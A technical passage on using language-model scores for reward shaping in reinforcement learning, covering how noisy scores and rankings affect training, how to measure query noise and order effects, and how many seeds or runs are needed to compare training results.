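If a language model reports the probability of each possible rating, a single query is enough to calculate the average rating. For example, if the model gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the average is 6.7. This removes the randomness in choosing the final rating, but not the randomness in any reasoning that the model writes first.

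### Training a network on noisy labels

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict noisy rewards and gave the learner the predictions in place of the rewards. If a table is used instead of a network, the prediction is the mean of N samples, so its variance is that of a single reward divided by N. A network combines evidence from many similar states, so it can help even if the agent never sees the same state twice.

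They tested the method with PPO on four simulated robots, with ten seeds each, and added independent Gaussian noise to every reward. The gain, measured as a share of the best baseline's improvement over a random policy, averaged 29% at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 176% at 0.4. Without noise, the method lost about 8% because it learned from an imperfect predictor.

The network should predict the potential rather than the shaping reward. Any function of the state, however inaccurate, gives shaping rewards that telescope exactly. If the network predicts shaping rewards directly, they may not telescope, so its errors can add up along an episode and change the best policy.

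The network can also learn from rankings. The training loss explains the result of Lin and colleagues that inconsistent rankings bring two states' scores together. Suppose a fraction a of the answers ranks state 1 above state 2. The network assigns this ranking the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between the two scores. The training loss for the pair is

−a ln p − (1 − a) ln(1 − p).

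The derivative of the loss with respect to d is p − a, so the loss is smallest when p = a. If the answers split evenly, p is one half at the minimum, so d is zero and the two scores are equal. If the answers are unanimous, no finite d minimizes the loss, and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

In a gridworld test with two locked doors, Lin and colleagues made the rankings inconsistent only for pairs with the agent in one block of the grid. Outside that block, the scores still rose gradually towards the goal.

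The theorem considers one pair at a time and treats a as known. With a single query per pair, a is always 0 or 1, so inconsistency can show up only through similar pairs. With ten queries, a model that guesses splits its answers evenly only 25% of the time. About a third of the time the split is 7 to 3 or more uneven, which puts the scores at least 0.85 apart.

Müller and Kudenko tried a different loss, the mean absolute error, which earlier work had found more robust to wrong labels. It made little difference on four robot tasks, possibly because their model's errors came from a bias toward the second image rather than from random mistakes. For a single pair, this loss equals a + (1 − 2a)p, where a is the share of answers favoring one image and p is the predicted probability that this image is preferred. The loss is smallest at p = 1 whenever a is above one half, so it pushes scores apart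 even when the answers split 51 to 49 and lacks the protection that Lin and colleagues describe.

A program can filter out order effects by asking the model about each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers. In Müller and Kudenko's audit, the filter would have discarded at least 87% of the pairs of different images on window-open. The consistent answers were mostly right on that task but mostly wrong on drawer-open and door-open, so the answers the filter keeps need checking against a few known ones.

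### Measuring the noise

Adding up the discounted shaping rewards of a finished episode checks the program without additional queries to the language model. If the terminal potential is zero, the sum should equal minus the score of the first state. A difference larger than rounding error means the program queries the model separately for the same state on arrival and departure, uses different prompts for the two, or leaves a nonzero potential at the end.

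The program can estimate σ by scoring 50 states from different stages of the agent's own episodes five times each, with the prompt and settings used in training. The variance of each state's five scores, averaged over the 50 states, estimates σ². If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate of σ from these 250 queries has a standard error of about 5%. The break-even formula uses this estimate and the multiplier c. Scoring the same states again during training also shows whether a new model version has shifted the potential.

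If the program uses different prompts to score arrival and departure, it should compare the prompts' average scores on the same states. At σ = 0.067, a gap of 0.01 between the averages equals two standard errors after about 360 scores per prompt.

A more direct test uses the gradient. The program scores every state in a batch of episodes twice and computes two gradient estimates for each episode, gᵢ and gᵢ', with the critic held fixed. The two estimates share everything except the query noise, so the average of

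‖gᵢ − gᵢ'‖²/2

is the variance that the noise adds. The program can then compute the gradient variance for the same episodes with and without shaping, using a separate critic for each version. If the shaped variance is higher than the unshaped one, but would be lower after subtracting the noise, then the noise is what makes shaping less efficient. If it would still be higher, the potential itself is a poor baseline.

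This comparison is fair only when both estimates have the same average, as they do with full returns. It also needs enough successes. At a success rate of 1%, a batch of 100 episodes contains one success on average, which is too few to estimate the unshaped variance.

### Comparing training runs

Only full training runs show whether shaping slows learning overall. Comparing shaped runs with unshaped ones is not enough to tell whether the potential is noisy or misleading, so a third group of runs should use the same scores averaged over several queries. If averaging makes the agent learn faster, noise was part of the problem. The main measure should be the number of samples needed to reach a target, because unbiased noise can delay learning without changing the final result.

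Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of runs determines the chance of missing a real difference or reporting a false one. For two groups whose results have a standard deviation of s, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference D at the usual 5% level requires about

15.7s²/D²

runs per group. For a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 16 runs per group, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 98.

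Giving both groups the same seeds helps only if the seed explains much of the variation. If paired results have correlation ρ, matching multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) separated the sources of variation by combining three independent sets of training data with eight seeds in each of three settings. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data and from unexplained differences between runs. At that level, matched seeds would reduce 16 runs per group to about 15. In online reinforcement learning, the data cannot stay matched for long, because the two agents act differently after their first updates.

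The five matched pairs in Wong and Campajola's trading experiment are too few to settle much. If their 95% interval is a standard t-interval, the differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 5.3. Detecting a true improvement as large as the 1.57 they measured would then take about 90 pairs.

Averages can also hide two distinct outcomes. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, the results formed two clusters, but five seeds were too few to show this, and the second cluster appeared only with the tenth. Tasks with sparse rewards often produce such clusters because an agent either finds the goal and learns quickly or never finds it. The share of successful runs is then a better measure than the mean, but it needs more data. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from 75% takes about 55 runs per group.

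When results are this far from a normal distribution, the usual formulas can also give a wrong estimate of the risk of error. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares how several tests perform when their assumptions fail. If the scores are cached, each seed should get its own cache so that the comparison includes the variation between caches.
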